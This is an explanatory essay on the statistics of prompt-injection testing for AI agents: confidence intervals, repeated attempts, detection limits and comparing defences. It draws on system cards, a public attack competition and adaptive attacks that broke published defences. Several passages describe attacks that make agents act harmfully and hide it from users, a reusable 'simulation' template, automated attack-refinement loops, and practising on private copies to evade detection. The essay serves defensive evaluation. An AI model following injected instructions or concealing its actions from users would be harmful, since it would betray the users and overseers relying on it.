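| Opus 4.5, coding, without | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, with extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, without extended thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% | 76% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with extended thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% | 100% |

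Even an attacker that learns succeeds far less often here than equal odds would predict. Learning may still help, because the one-attempt figures probably average over all the rounds and so include any improvement Shade made along the way. The 200-attempt figures for coding are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40 scenarios, and a single attempt in each of 40 scenarios couldn't produce the one-attempt rate of 0.3%.

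Testers can look for learning by recording the round in which each scenario first breaks. The number of scenarios that break in round j, divided by the number still unbroken before that round, gives the risk in that round. Without learning, this risk tends to fall as the easy scenarios drop out. A rising risk is therefore evidence that the attacker is improving, while a falling risk is ambiguous because the loss of easy scenarios can hide some learning. Extending the curve beyond the last round means assuming that the attacker will keep learning at the same pace, and neither the beta-binomial model nor the power law is grounds for that assumption.

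### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition in which people adapted the attacks themselves. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. The scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use. Participants wrote the hostile text, saw the agent's response and decided whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and any success they failed to recognize counted as a failure.

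To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final response. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. The rates for the harmful action alone were about 2% and 16%.

For every model, the total number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This is consistent with the flattening curves, because repeated successes in the same scenario keep adding to the total. Opus 4.5 had about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts, but in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If attempts had been spread evenly and had the same chance of success in every scenario, that many successes would have broken about 30 scenarios. Participants could choose which scenarios to attack, so part of the difference may come from scenarios that few people attacked.

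The results also show that one attack strategy can work in many scenarios. One participant used a template to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template produced 63 successful attacks in 21 scenarios on nine models. Success counts for several models rose more steeply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found and were reusing similar strategies. Estimates that treat scenarios as independent don't account for such discoveries.

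Gray Swan then built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. An attack needed to work only once to qualify, and many failed when the team reran them on the same model. Selecting attacks this way makes such failures likely, because some unreliable attacks succeed by chance. Suppose participants try 105 attacks once each, of which 100 work 5% of the time and five work 60% of the time. On average, five of the weak attacks and three of the strong ones succeed and enter the benchmark. Only about 26% of reruns of those eight attacks would succeed, even though all eight worked the first time.

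Anthropic gives more recent results on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark in the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The much higher ART figures for Opus 4.5 come from a different set of attacks, so the gap doesn't measure how much the models improved.

Fable 5.1's results look like equal odds, but they depend on only five successes in 7,124 runs. These runs would make about 475 sets of 15. If the five successes fell in different sets, the rate at 15 attempts would be 5/475, or about 1.0%, and the rate at 10 would be two-thirds of that. The curve is therefore weak evidence of how the risk would grow. With an average rate of 0.07% per attempt, the any-success rate at 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1% to 7%, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the average.

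### When retries cost money or raise the alarm

People often object to results with 100 or 200 attempts because real attackers can't keep trying for free. An attacker who wants a profit will stop when the expected gain from the next attempt is less than its cost. In the beta-binomial model, the expected chance of success after m failures is α/(α + β + m). With the values fitted to Opus 4.5, this falls from 4.7% at the start to 0.9% after 100 failures. If success is worth $1,000, the expected gain from the next attempt falls from $47 to $9. In the model with immune scenarios, it falls to about 5 cents, because a target that has resisted 100 attempts is almost certainly immune.

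Detection can set a firmer limit. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting someone who stops the attacker. An attempt then has three possible results: success, with probability p; detection, with probability (1 − p)d; or an unnoticed failure, after which the attacker tries again. Only success and detection end the attack, so with unlimited attempts the total chance of success is

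p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success per attempt | 1% detection | 10% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Without detection, every total would eventually reach 100%. The effect of detection depends on how p compares with d. Even a 10% chance of detection greatly lowers the total for an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts, but it lowers the total much less for one that works once in 20.

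As with other any-success rates, testers should calculate the limit for each scenario and then average. With 10% detection, the email agent's measured rates give an average limit of 3.6%, compared with 5% without detection. Putting the pooled rate of 1.5% into the formula instead gives 13%. The formula assumes that p stays constant, so an attacker who learns from failures can exceed the limit.

Testers can estimate d by running the full product and counting the failed attempts that trigger an alert. The competition couldn't measure d because Gray Swan had asked providers to turn off their filters and classifiers. An alert stops an attacker only if it leads to action that prevents further attempts. Deleting the hostile email isn't enough if the attacker can send another from a new address.

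Attackers can also avoid detection by practising on their own copy of the agent, where nobody is watching for failed attempts, and sending only the attack that works best. Or they can spread their attempts over many targets. At p = 0.1% and d = 10%, an attacker has about a 1% chance of success against one company, but a 63% chance of at least one success against 100 companies that don't share alerts.

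## Comparing two agents or two defences

Suppose the company adds a filter that searches incoming mail for hidden instructions, then runs the new version ten times on each of the same 40 scenarios. Attacks hijacked the original agent in 6 of 400 runs and the new version in none. How strongly this supports the filter depends on whether the company counts runs or scenarios.

### Scenario by scenario

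Both versions should face the same scenarios and attacks, with the same number of runs and the same checker, and the testers should mix the runs of the two versions in random order. An adaptive attacker writes different attacks for each version, so there testers can only keep the attacker's program and budget the same. For each scenario, they subtract one version's measured rate from the other's:

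d_i = p_A,i − p_B,i

Subtracting one version's rate from the other's in each scenario cancels out anything that makes the scenario equally risky for both. The cluster standard error and the cluster bootstrap work as before, with these differences in place of the rates, and the bootstrap keeps both versions' runs of each scenario together. In the email test, the filtered agent was never hijacked, so the differences equal the original agent's rates, and only two scenarios have a nonzero difference. The average difference is 1.5 percentage points, with the same bootstrap interval as before, from 0 to 4.25.

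A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the two versions were equally secure. By convention, a difference is significant if the p-value is below 0.05. If the versions were equally secure, each scenario's difference would be equally likely to favour either version, so a sign-flip test compares the measured result with the results from every combination of signs. Two scenarios with a difference have four combinations, and both scenarios favour the same version in two of them, so the p-value can't be below 0.5. With m such scenarios, it can't be below 2/2^m, so at least six scenarios must show a difference before the result can be significant.

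Fisher's exact test on the pooled runs, 6 in 400 against 0 in 400, gives a very different result, a p-value of 0.031, because it counts five hijackings in one scenario as five independent pieces of evidence.

The company can also test whether the filter changed anything in just these 40 scenarios. It shuffles the version labels among the 20 runs of each scenario and counts how often all six hijackings land on the same version, which gives a p-value of 0.016. The company therefore has good evidence that the filter helps in the scenarios it tested, but almost none about how far the benefit extends to others.

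### Fisher, McNemar and Wilcoxon

Fisher's exact test compares two separate samples of yes-or-no outcomes. Given the total number of successes, it calculates how likely each division of them between the samples would be by chance. It suits experiments in which each agent runs once on each scenario in its own random set. Repeated runs of one scenario violate its assumption that outcomes are independent.

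McNemar's test is for two agents that each faced the same scenarios once. Scenarios in which both agents resisted or both fell can't favour either, so the test uses only b, the number in which only the first agent fell, and c, the number in which only the second did:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose two agents are tested on the same 200 scenarios. The attack succeeds against only the first agent in 15 scenarios (b = 15), only the second in 5 (c = 5), and both in another 10, so the attack success rates are 12.5% and 7.5%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.025, or 0.041 in its exact version, which treats each of the 20 disagreements as a fair coin flip. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives about 0.13.

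A small paired test is enough to detect a large difference. Li and colleagues ran their adaptive search on the same 30 targets with and without their defence. It succeeded on 21 targets without the defence and on none with it, so all 21 differences in outcome favour the defence. The exact p-value is about one in a million.

To use McNemar's test on repeated runs, testers must first reduce each agent's runs to one outcome per scenario, such as whether the agent was hijacked in any run. Ten repeats of a scenario can't be counted as ten pairs, because they share a scenario and because matching the first run of one agent with the first run of the other is arbitrary.

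The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses more of the information in repeats. It takes the difference in the number of successes in each scenario, drops the zeros, ranks the rest by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Each scenario still counts once, but a fall from five hijackings to two can affect the result. The test assumes the differences would be symmetric around zero if the agents were equally secure. Because it uses ranks, it doesn't test the average ASR directly. One scenario with a huge difference can dominate the average but not the ranks. In the email test, it would drop 38 scenarios and rank the other two.

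Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used both tests on their desktop agents, running each task three times. For McNemar's test, they counted a task as solved only if all three runs succeeded. With clearer instructions, Claude solved a net 22 more tasks in all three runs, which was significant, but its average gain of 0.089 successes per task was not. Kimi's net gain of 9 tasks was not significant, but its average gain of 0.141 successes per task was. Consistency and average performance are different outcomes, so testers should decide which one matters before they choose a test.

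### How many runs a difference takes

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With n independent runs per agent, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of sqrt([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n). The measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

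n = 2.80² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

Distinguishing a 2% attack success rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 runs per agent, or about 2,500 with Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative. Distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 runs per agent, although one rate is still double the other.

Pairing reduces the number of scenarios needed if attacks tend to succeed against both agents in the same scenarios, but not if the agents' outcomes are unrelated. With one run per scenario, the expression in square brackets becomes the share of scenarios in which the agents' outcomes differ, minus (p_A − p_B)². If every attack that succeeds against the safer agent also succeeds against the other, their outcomes differ in only 1% of scenarios, and about 780 scenarios are enough.

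Repeats add clustering. Suppose the weaker agent has the email test's intraclass correlation of 0.37, and the safer agent has exactly half its success probability in every scenario. Telling 2% from 1% then takes:

| Design | Scenarios per agent | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenarios, one run each | 2,316 | 2,316 |
| Same scenarios, one run each | 1,747 | 1,747 |
| Different scenarios, ten runs each | 872 | 8,720 |
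| Same scenarios, ten runs each | 303 | 3,030 |

With ten runs per scenario, pairing cuts the number of scenarios needed by about two thirds. The paired design still needs over 300 scenarios to detect this difference reliably. With the company's 40, it would detect the difference only about 17% of the time.

### Two near-ties

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports a computer-use test run with and without injection filters. In the runs labelled "without thinking", the ASR was 0.39% without the filters (11 successes in 2,800 attempts) and 0.43% with them (12 in 2,800). Anthropic calls the difference indistinguishable from noise.

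If the filters had no effect, each of the 23 successes would be about equally likely to come from either condition. A split of 12 to 11 is as even as possible, so the p-value is 1. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37, so the filters could have cut the success rate by three quarters or almost doubled it. The real uncertainty is larger because all the successes in each condition came from a single scenario. Detecting a true difference as small as the one observed would take about half a million independent attempts per condition.

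These runs were among those that had used thinking by mistake. In the corrected September figures, which also include fallbacks to older models, the rates are 3.57% without the filters and 3.29% with them, or about 100 and 92 successes. The difference is still well within noise, although both rates are roughly eight or nine times as high as the uncorrected ones.

The September card has the other near-tie, also in computer use. Attacks succeeded 2 times in 2,800 against Claude Fable 5.1 and 5 times in 2,800 against Opus 5. Anthropic again attributes no meaning to the gap. If the two models were equally vulnerable, seven successes would split at least this unevenly 45% of the time. Even if Fable 5.1 had resisted every attempt, the p-value would have been 0.06. If the measured rates were the true ones, telling them apart would take about 17,000 independent attempts per model.

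Counting scenarios rather than successes makes the result even weaker and reverses the order. Fable 5.1's two successes came from two of the 14 scenarios, while Opus 5's five came from one. At most three scenarios show a difference, so a sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.25. One of Fable 5.1's two successes came through the older fallback model.

Both cards print the best score in each column in bold without accounting for the margin of error, as noted in the captions. By that rule, Fable 5.1 has the best computer-use score, at 0.07% against 0.18%. The written comparisons can also be stronger than the data support. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as somewhat less robust than Mythos 5 in the July coding test, where attacks succeeded about 45 times against Opus 5 and about 36 times against Mythos 5, in 8,000 attempts each. Even if the attempts were independent, the p-value for that difference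 would be about 0.37.

### When two rates measure different things

Running more trials doesn't make two rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published ASR comparisons fail for this reason. They treat a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, the attacker's goals, the attacker's resources and access, and how the testers combine several attempts into one result.

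A meaningful comparison of two attack success rates (ASRs) must meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately estimate the intended probability.

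Their main example concerns jailbreaks of the chat model Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89% for their method, which varies the settings used to generate text, and 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The first method generated 392 responses per request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while GCG generated only one response, using its final string. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries alone could produce a large gap.

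Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses at each setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the any-success rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success rate of many requests but raised others slightly above zero, and a small chance of success per try becomes a large chance of at least one success in 49 tries. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries, though with a different judge. A new attack should therefore have to beat repeating the unmodified request the same number of times.

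Other examples concern validity. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, so a high ASR on that set is weak evidence about safety. Judge error can also differ between targets. In a constructed case, two systems have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured ASR is 60% for one and 46% for the other because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each.

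Tests of agents have the same problems. Between Anthropic's two cards, Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark gained nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks, and the tests began to include fallbacks. Opus 5's ASR at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% in September with Opus 5's July figure gives a twofold gap, but comparing the two models within the September card gives a nearly fivefold one. Anthropic also leaves out models that were targets in the competitions behind the benchmark, because attackers had tailored attacks to them.

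Comparisons between companies are even harder. According to a VentureBeat table, Anthropic published injection tests for Opus 4.8 on four kinds of task, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with known attacks on connectors to other services, Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3. Even within one study, the attacker's access can differ. Na and colleagues warn against ranking the roles in their trading system by ASR, because some attacks only planted web content while others rewrote an agent's prompt.

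Published criticism of the argument is hard to find, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, teaches the same two conditions. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), concluded more broadly that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later version is easier to defend because it specifies when a comparison works.

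The two conditions are sufficient for a fair comparison but not strictly necessary. If one agent has an ASR of 60% and another 1%, a modest difference in judge error can't explain the gap. Attacks can also be compared fairly without giving each the same number of tries. GCG spends 500 optimization steps on each request and needs access to the model's weights, while repeated sampling needs neither. An attacker with a fixed budget would want to compare the methods at equal cost, and repeated sampling might fairly come out ahead.

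### Many models, many attacks

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one such false alarm. Comparing every pair among 13 models takes 78 tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value must be 0.0025 or lower. Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Both methods remain valid when the tests share scenarios or models.

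Na and colleagues compared five attacks in pairs, once for attacks that aimed to make the system buy and once for attacks that aimed to make it sell. Of the 20 p-values, 15 were below 0.05. Thirteen of these were below 0.001 and remain significant after either correction. Another, 0.017, is not significant after either. The remaining one, 0.003, is for the comparison between hidden instructions in social media posts and a persuasive agent in the system's internal debate. It is below Holm's limit of 0.0071, but the test appears to count each trading day twice for the persuasive agent, once for each order of the debate. Counting each day once gives a p-value of about 0.008, which is above the limit. The tests also treat the attacks as separate samples, although they largely ran on the same days, so a paired test would have suited the data better.

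Counting wins across a large table has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues report that their defence had the strictly lowest ASR in 62 of 79 columns and tied for lowest in 14. Some gaps are far too large to be due to chance, such as a fall from 99.8% to 5.1% on AgentDojo with a DeepSeek model, but others could be. On the WASP benchmark with a Qwen model, the defence had an ASR of 7.14% and the next best had 14.29%. These rates are consistent with 3 and 6 successes in 42 cases each, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.5. The columns also share models and benchmarks, so their results are not independent.

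### Reporting the best attack

Li and colleagues' main table gives only the most successful group of attacks for each benchmark and model. This is sensible if the attacker can pick the best method, but the highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high. Suppose ten attacks each have a true ASR of 10% and testers run each one 50 times. The highest measured rate will average 17%. With 500 runs per attack, it will average about 12%.

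The bias can make equally secure agents appear to differ. If testers try three such attacks on one agent and ten on the other, with 50 runs per attack, the highest success rates will average about 14% and 17%. Using the same number of attacks and runs makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the bias from either rate.

Testers can remove the selection bias by choosing the best attack from one set of runs and measuring its ASR in a new set. For the result to generalize to new scenarios, the second set must use scenarios that weren't in the first. When comparing defences, testers should select the best attack against each one separately, because an attack that works well against one defence may fail against another.

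## What a tested rate says about attacks that were not tested

Real attackers also pick whatever works best, and they can use attacks that the testers never tried. Suppose the email agent passes a test of 400 independent runs, each with an attack drawn at random from a pool of 10,000. The upper bound on its ASR is 0.75%. Now suppose five attacks in the pool work 80% of the time and the other 9,995 never work. The average ASR is 0.04%, so the bound is correct, and the agent had an 85% chance of passing. But an attacker who knows one of the five attacks succeeds 80% of the time. An attacker can find one by trying random attacks from the pool on their own copy of the agent until one succeeds, which takes 2,500 attempts on average.

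A confidence bound applies only to the population from which the testers drew their attacks. It can be stretched to another population if the two don't differ too much. Let w_j be the share of test attempts that use attack j, v_j its share among real attacks, and p_j its success rate. Then

real ASR = Σ v_j p_j = Σ (v_j / w_j) × w_j p_j ≤ M × tested ASR

where M is the largest of the ratios v_j / w_j. If real attackers use no attack more than ten times as often as the test did, a bound of 0.75% becomes 7.5%. An attacker who always uses one attack from the pool of 10,000 has an M of 10,000, which makes the bound useless. For a new attack w_j is zero, so the test sets no limit at all.

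### Static sets and adaptive attackers

A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks that testers replay against each agent. Developers may have trained their models on the public collections, so a low rate may only show that the agent has learned to resist those particular attacks, and an adaptive attacker can write new ones.

CAISI measured the difference in January 2025, on the same Claude model from October 2024 that it used for its experiment with 25 attempts. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four environments: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81%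 of the time on workspace tasks they had held out.

The tasks were held out, so the 81% can't come from tailoring the attacks to them. CAISI compares the best attack of each kind, which may inflate both figures a little, but that can't explain a gap of 70 points. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's environment.

The model is now old, but the same thing happened to defences of many kinds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of them had originally reported success rates near zero. Against most of them, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The automated attacks all work in a loop: a program proposes attacks, scores the target's responses, keeps the most promising attacks and uses them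 to write better ones. These are three of the results on AgentDojo:

| Defence | How it works | Static attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

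Separate detectors did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and the search attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against each of the other three. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about its design and 95% when the attacker knew all of it. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the defence, because designs tend to leak and a determined attacker can often work them out.

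Part of the gap between the columns may come from extra tries, because the adaptive attacker refines an attack many times before it counts as a failure. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 tries would produce at least one success about 95% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing along the way. The attacker also had a large computing budget and could see the detectors' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues studied whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it takes. Their rates are strong evidence that the defences fail against a capable attacker, but they don't predict the share of real attacks that would succeed. Extra tries are less of a concern in CAISI's comparison, because its team finished writing the attacks before testing them on the held-out tasks.

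A defence that withstands an automated attack can still fail against human attackers. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find. This doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker, because the participants together had far more chances than one program.

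Adaptive tests are also more prone to judging errors, because a program that optimizes its attacks for a high score may find ones that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks by hand.

Static sets are still useful for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness and for comparing agents on identical attacks. They also measure the risk from people who copy known attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can partly block these attacks. A high success rate on a static set is a clear warning, but a low rate is weak evidence that the agent would resist an attacker who writes new attacks.

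### Two attackers on the same 40 scenarios

In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports coding tests with two versions of Shade. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts in each of the same 40 scenarios. The table shows the share of successful attempts against models with extended thinking, with and without Anthropic's injection filters.

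| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Older attacker, with filters | Newer attacker, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |

No confidence interval around the older results would have included the newer ones. If the 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 had been independent, the 95% interval would have run from 2.3% to 3.0%. If they had been as correlated as those in the email test, with an intraclass correlation of 0.37, the upper limit would still have been 5.7%. More repeats would only have narrowed the interval around the older attacker's rate.

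The newer attacker also reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5's ASR was less than a third of Fable 5.1's against the older attacker, but 1.6 times Fable 5.1's against the newer one. Part of the reversal comes from the fallback model, which produced every success recorded against Fable 5.1. It answered 95% of Fable 5.1's requests in the older test but only about 64% in the newer one. A customer who chose Opus 5 because of the older result would still have bought the product that was more vulnerable to the newer attacker.

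The measured benefit of a defence also depends on the attacker. The filters stopped about 70% of the older attacker's successes against Sonnet 5, but only 19% of the newer attacker's. Against Opus 5, they stopped 85% of the older attacker's successes and 80% of the newer attacker's. A developer can't assume that a reduction measured with one attacker will hold for another, even for the same model.

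The difference is even larger when the comparison is with static attacks. On the coding part of Gray Swan's benchmark of existing attacks, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 0.3% against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts. The newer version of Shade succeeded in 57% of single attempts. The scenarios differ, so not all of this gap comes from the attacker. The fallback model also answered a large share of the requests in both tests.

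Anthropic calls these adaptive tests deliberately permissive because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying. Anthropic regards the newer version of Shade as a useful stress test that doesn't represent expected attacks, and plans to make it the main coding benchmark.

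Shade was trained on the test scenarios, so the 91% for Opus 5 could be well above the rate in a scenario it had never seen. Running Shade on held-out scenarios would show how large the difference is. But CAISI's attacks worked on held-out tasks and in other environments, so there is no reason to assume that the advantage from training would disappear. A real attacker can also install a widely sold coding agent and build realistic scenarios to practise on. The older attacker had one disadvantage compared with a real one, because Gray Swan had not retrained it against the new models.

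The point about many attempts matters less here, because an attacker who succeeds on 91% of attempts rarely needs a second one. The attempts that matter took place during training, when the target could not notice them.

### A counterexample to a clean test

A test of Claude Code's auto mode recorded no successful attacks in 720 attempts per model, but a new attack succeeded soon afterwards. The month before Anthropic announced the test result, Anthropic's Cat Wu had said in a public conversation that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Later in August 2026, wunderwuzzi published a targeted attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger ran three variants five times each, and each variant succeeded three or four times. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main variant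 succeeded in three of five runs.

Five runs are far too few to estimate an attack's success rate. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%, and four in five with 28% to 99%. But one confirmed success is enough to refute the claim that no attack works, because that claim is about every possible attack rather than how often a particular one succeeds.

The result also shows that this attack is unlike the typical attack in the clean test. The highest ASR compatible with that test was 4.1%. At that rate, only about one in 1,500 sets of five runs would include three or more successes. The result doesn't contradict the 4.1% bound, because Rehberger built the attack to succeed and did not draw it at random from the 72 scenarios.

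When an attack is chosen for its success, its measured rate tends to be higher than its true rate. This doesn't weaken the refutation, because even an attack with a true rate of 20% works. According to The Next Web, Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but "not comprehensive".

The attack may not belong to the category the clean test covered. Willison first presented it as a prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic one, because the agent never followed a malicious instruction from the attacker. A sound test of indirect prompt injection could therefore miss it. The category makes no difference to the user, because the attacker's code runs either way.

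Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, reported by The Next Web, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and said it did not guarantee security. In its original announcement, which was also more cautious than Wu's remark, Anthropic wrote that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

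Rehberger advises isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access, and Crosley agrees. Such limits don't depend on recognizing an attack, so they can help against attacks that nobody has tested. For example, if the email agent has no access to login codes, no message can make it forward one.

### Sampling attackers

Developers who fix a weakness should at least test the fix on attacks they haven't seen. Anthropic describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran such a test on auto mode's classifier. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to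 7%.

This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. But both sets came from Apollo, and the result doesn't measure how well the new classifier would work against someone who studied it to find a way around it.

To support a claim about new attackers, testers can treat the attackers as the sample. They recruit independent teams, give each one the same time, access and budget, and count each team as a single trial. If five teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 45%. If 30 teams all fail, it is 9.5%. Thousands of attempts by one team don't improve these bounds, because the team still counts as one trial. The teams also have to be about as skilled as the attackers in the claim, and they shouldn't share ideas during the test.

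Rehberger's attack can't be used to estimate such a share, because nobody knows how many other people tried to break auto mode and failed.

### How to word a claim

A claim about resistance should identify the version of the agent and its safeguards, the source of the attacks, and what the attacker could do. It should also give the number of scenarios and repeats, the measure with its interval, and anything the test left out. Omitting any of these can change how a reader understands the result. For example, against the newer version of Shade, Opus 5 had an ASR of 91% without injection filters and 18% with them. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 differ so much between environments that reporting only one would be misleading. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, while in a graphical interface, 200 attempts broke through 78.6% of the time without safeguards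 and 57.1% of the time with them.

For the email agent's original test, the company could write:

> In November 2026, the company tested version 1.0 of its email agent with default settings and no injection filter. Its own testers wrote 40 scenarios, each with one mailbox, one user request and one email containing a hidden instruction. They did not revise the emails after seeing the agent's responses. They ran each scenario ten times from the same starting state and excluded no runs. The agent carried out the hidden instruction in 6 of 400 runs, an average attack success rate of 1.5% (95% interval 0% to 4.25%, from resampling scenarios). At least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 2 of 40 scenarios, or 5% (exact 95% interval 0.6% to 17%). Both intervals treat the scenarios as a random sample of similar emails. The test did not cover attackers who adapt, mailboxes with several hostile messages,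 or other kinds of attack.

The second interval is safer, because resampling can give intervals that are too narrow when few scenarios are vulnerable. Random sampling of the scenarios also matters. If the testers wrote whatever scenarios came to mind, the intervals describe a hypothetical population of scenarios that the same testers might have written.

After the clean test of the repaired agent, the claim would change to: "None of 400 attempts succeeded. At 95% confidence, at least one of ten attempts with an unchanged email would succeed in no more than 7.2% of scenarios like these." It would still state the version, the attacks and the exclusions. The measured ASR of 0% would not justify claiming "Our agent blocks 100% of prompt injections."

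A tested rate also needs a date and a version because products change. The comparison of auto mode with OpenAI's Codex used the versions available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published it three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of the tested mode, and Anthropic noted that this could change the results.

### What the developers publish

By these criteria, Anthropic's cards contain much of what a reader needs. The September card gives the model, the thinking setting and the safeguards, describes the attackers, reports successful attempts and broken scenarios, and explains how fallbacks affected the results. But its tables of adaptive injection tests have no confidence intervals, although the card gives margins of error for other tests, such as those on elections. It also omits the number of successes in each scenario, which readers would need to calculate the intervals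 themselves.

It also matters which result a report puts in its summary. Anthropic warns in the card that static benchmarks can create a false sense of security, citing Nasr and colleagues. Yet the summary at the front mentions only Fable 5.1's record result on Gray Swan's benchmark of existing attacks. The 57% from the newer adaptive attacker appears more than 80 pages later.

OpenAI and Google published less, according to the VentureBeat comparison described earlier. OpenAI's figures came from a static test of one part of its product, and Google reported no injection benchmark. The comparison predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so it does not show what either company publishes for its newest models.

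Some of the public figures for other developers' models come from Anthropic, whose September card includes Gray Swan's results for them. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. The rate was between 24% and 53% for most of the other companies' remaining models. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to include. The Claude models ran without injection filters, while Anthropic said only that the other models may or may not have had extra safeguards.

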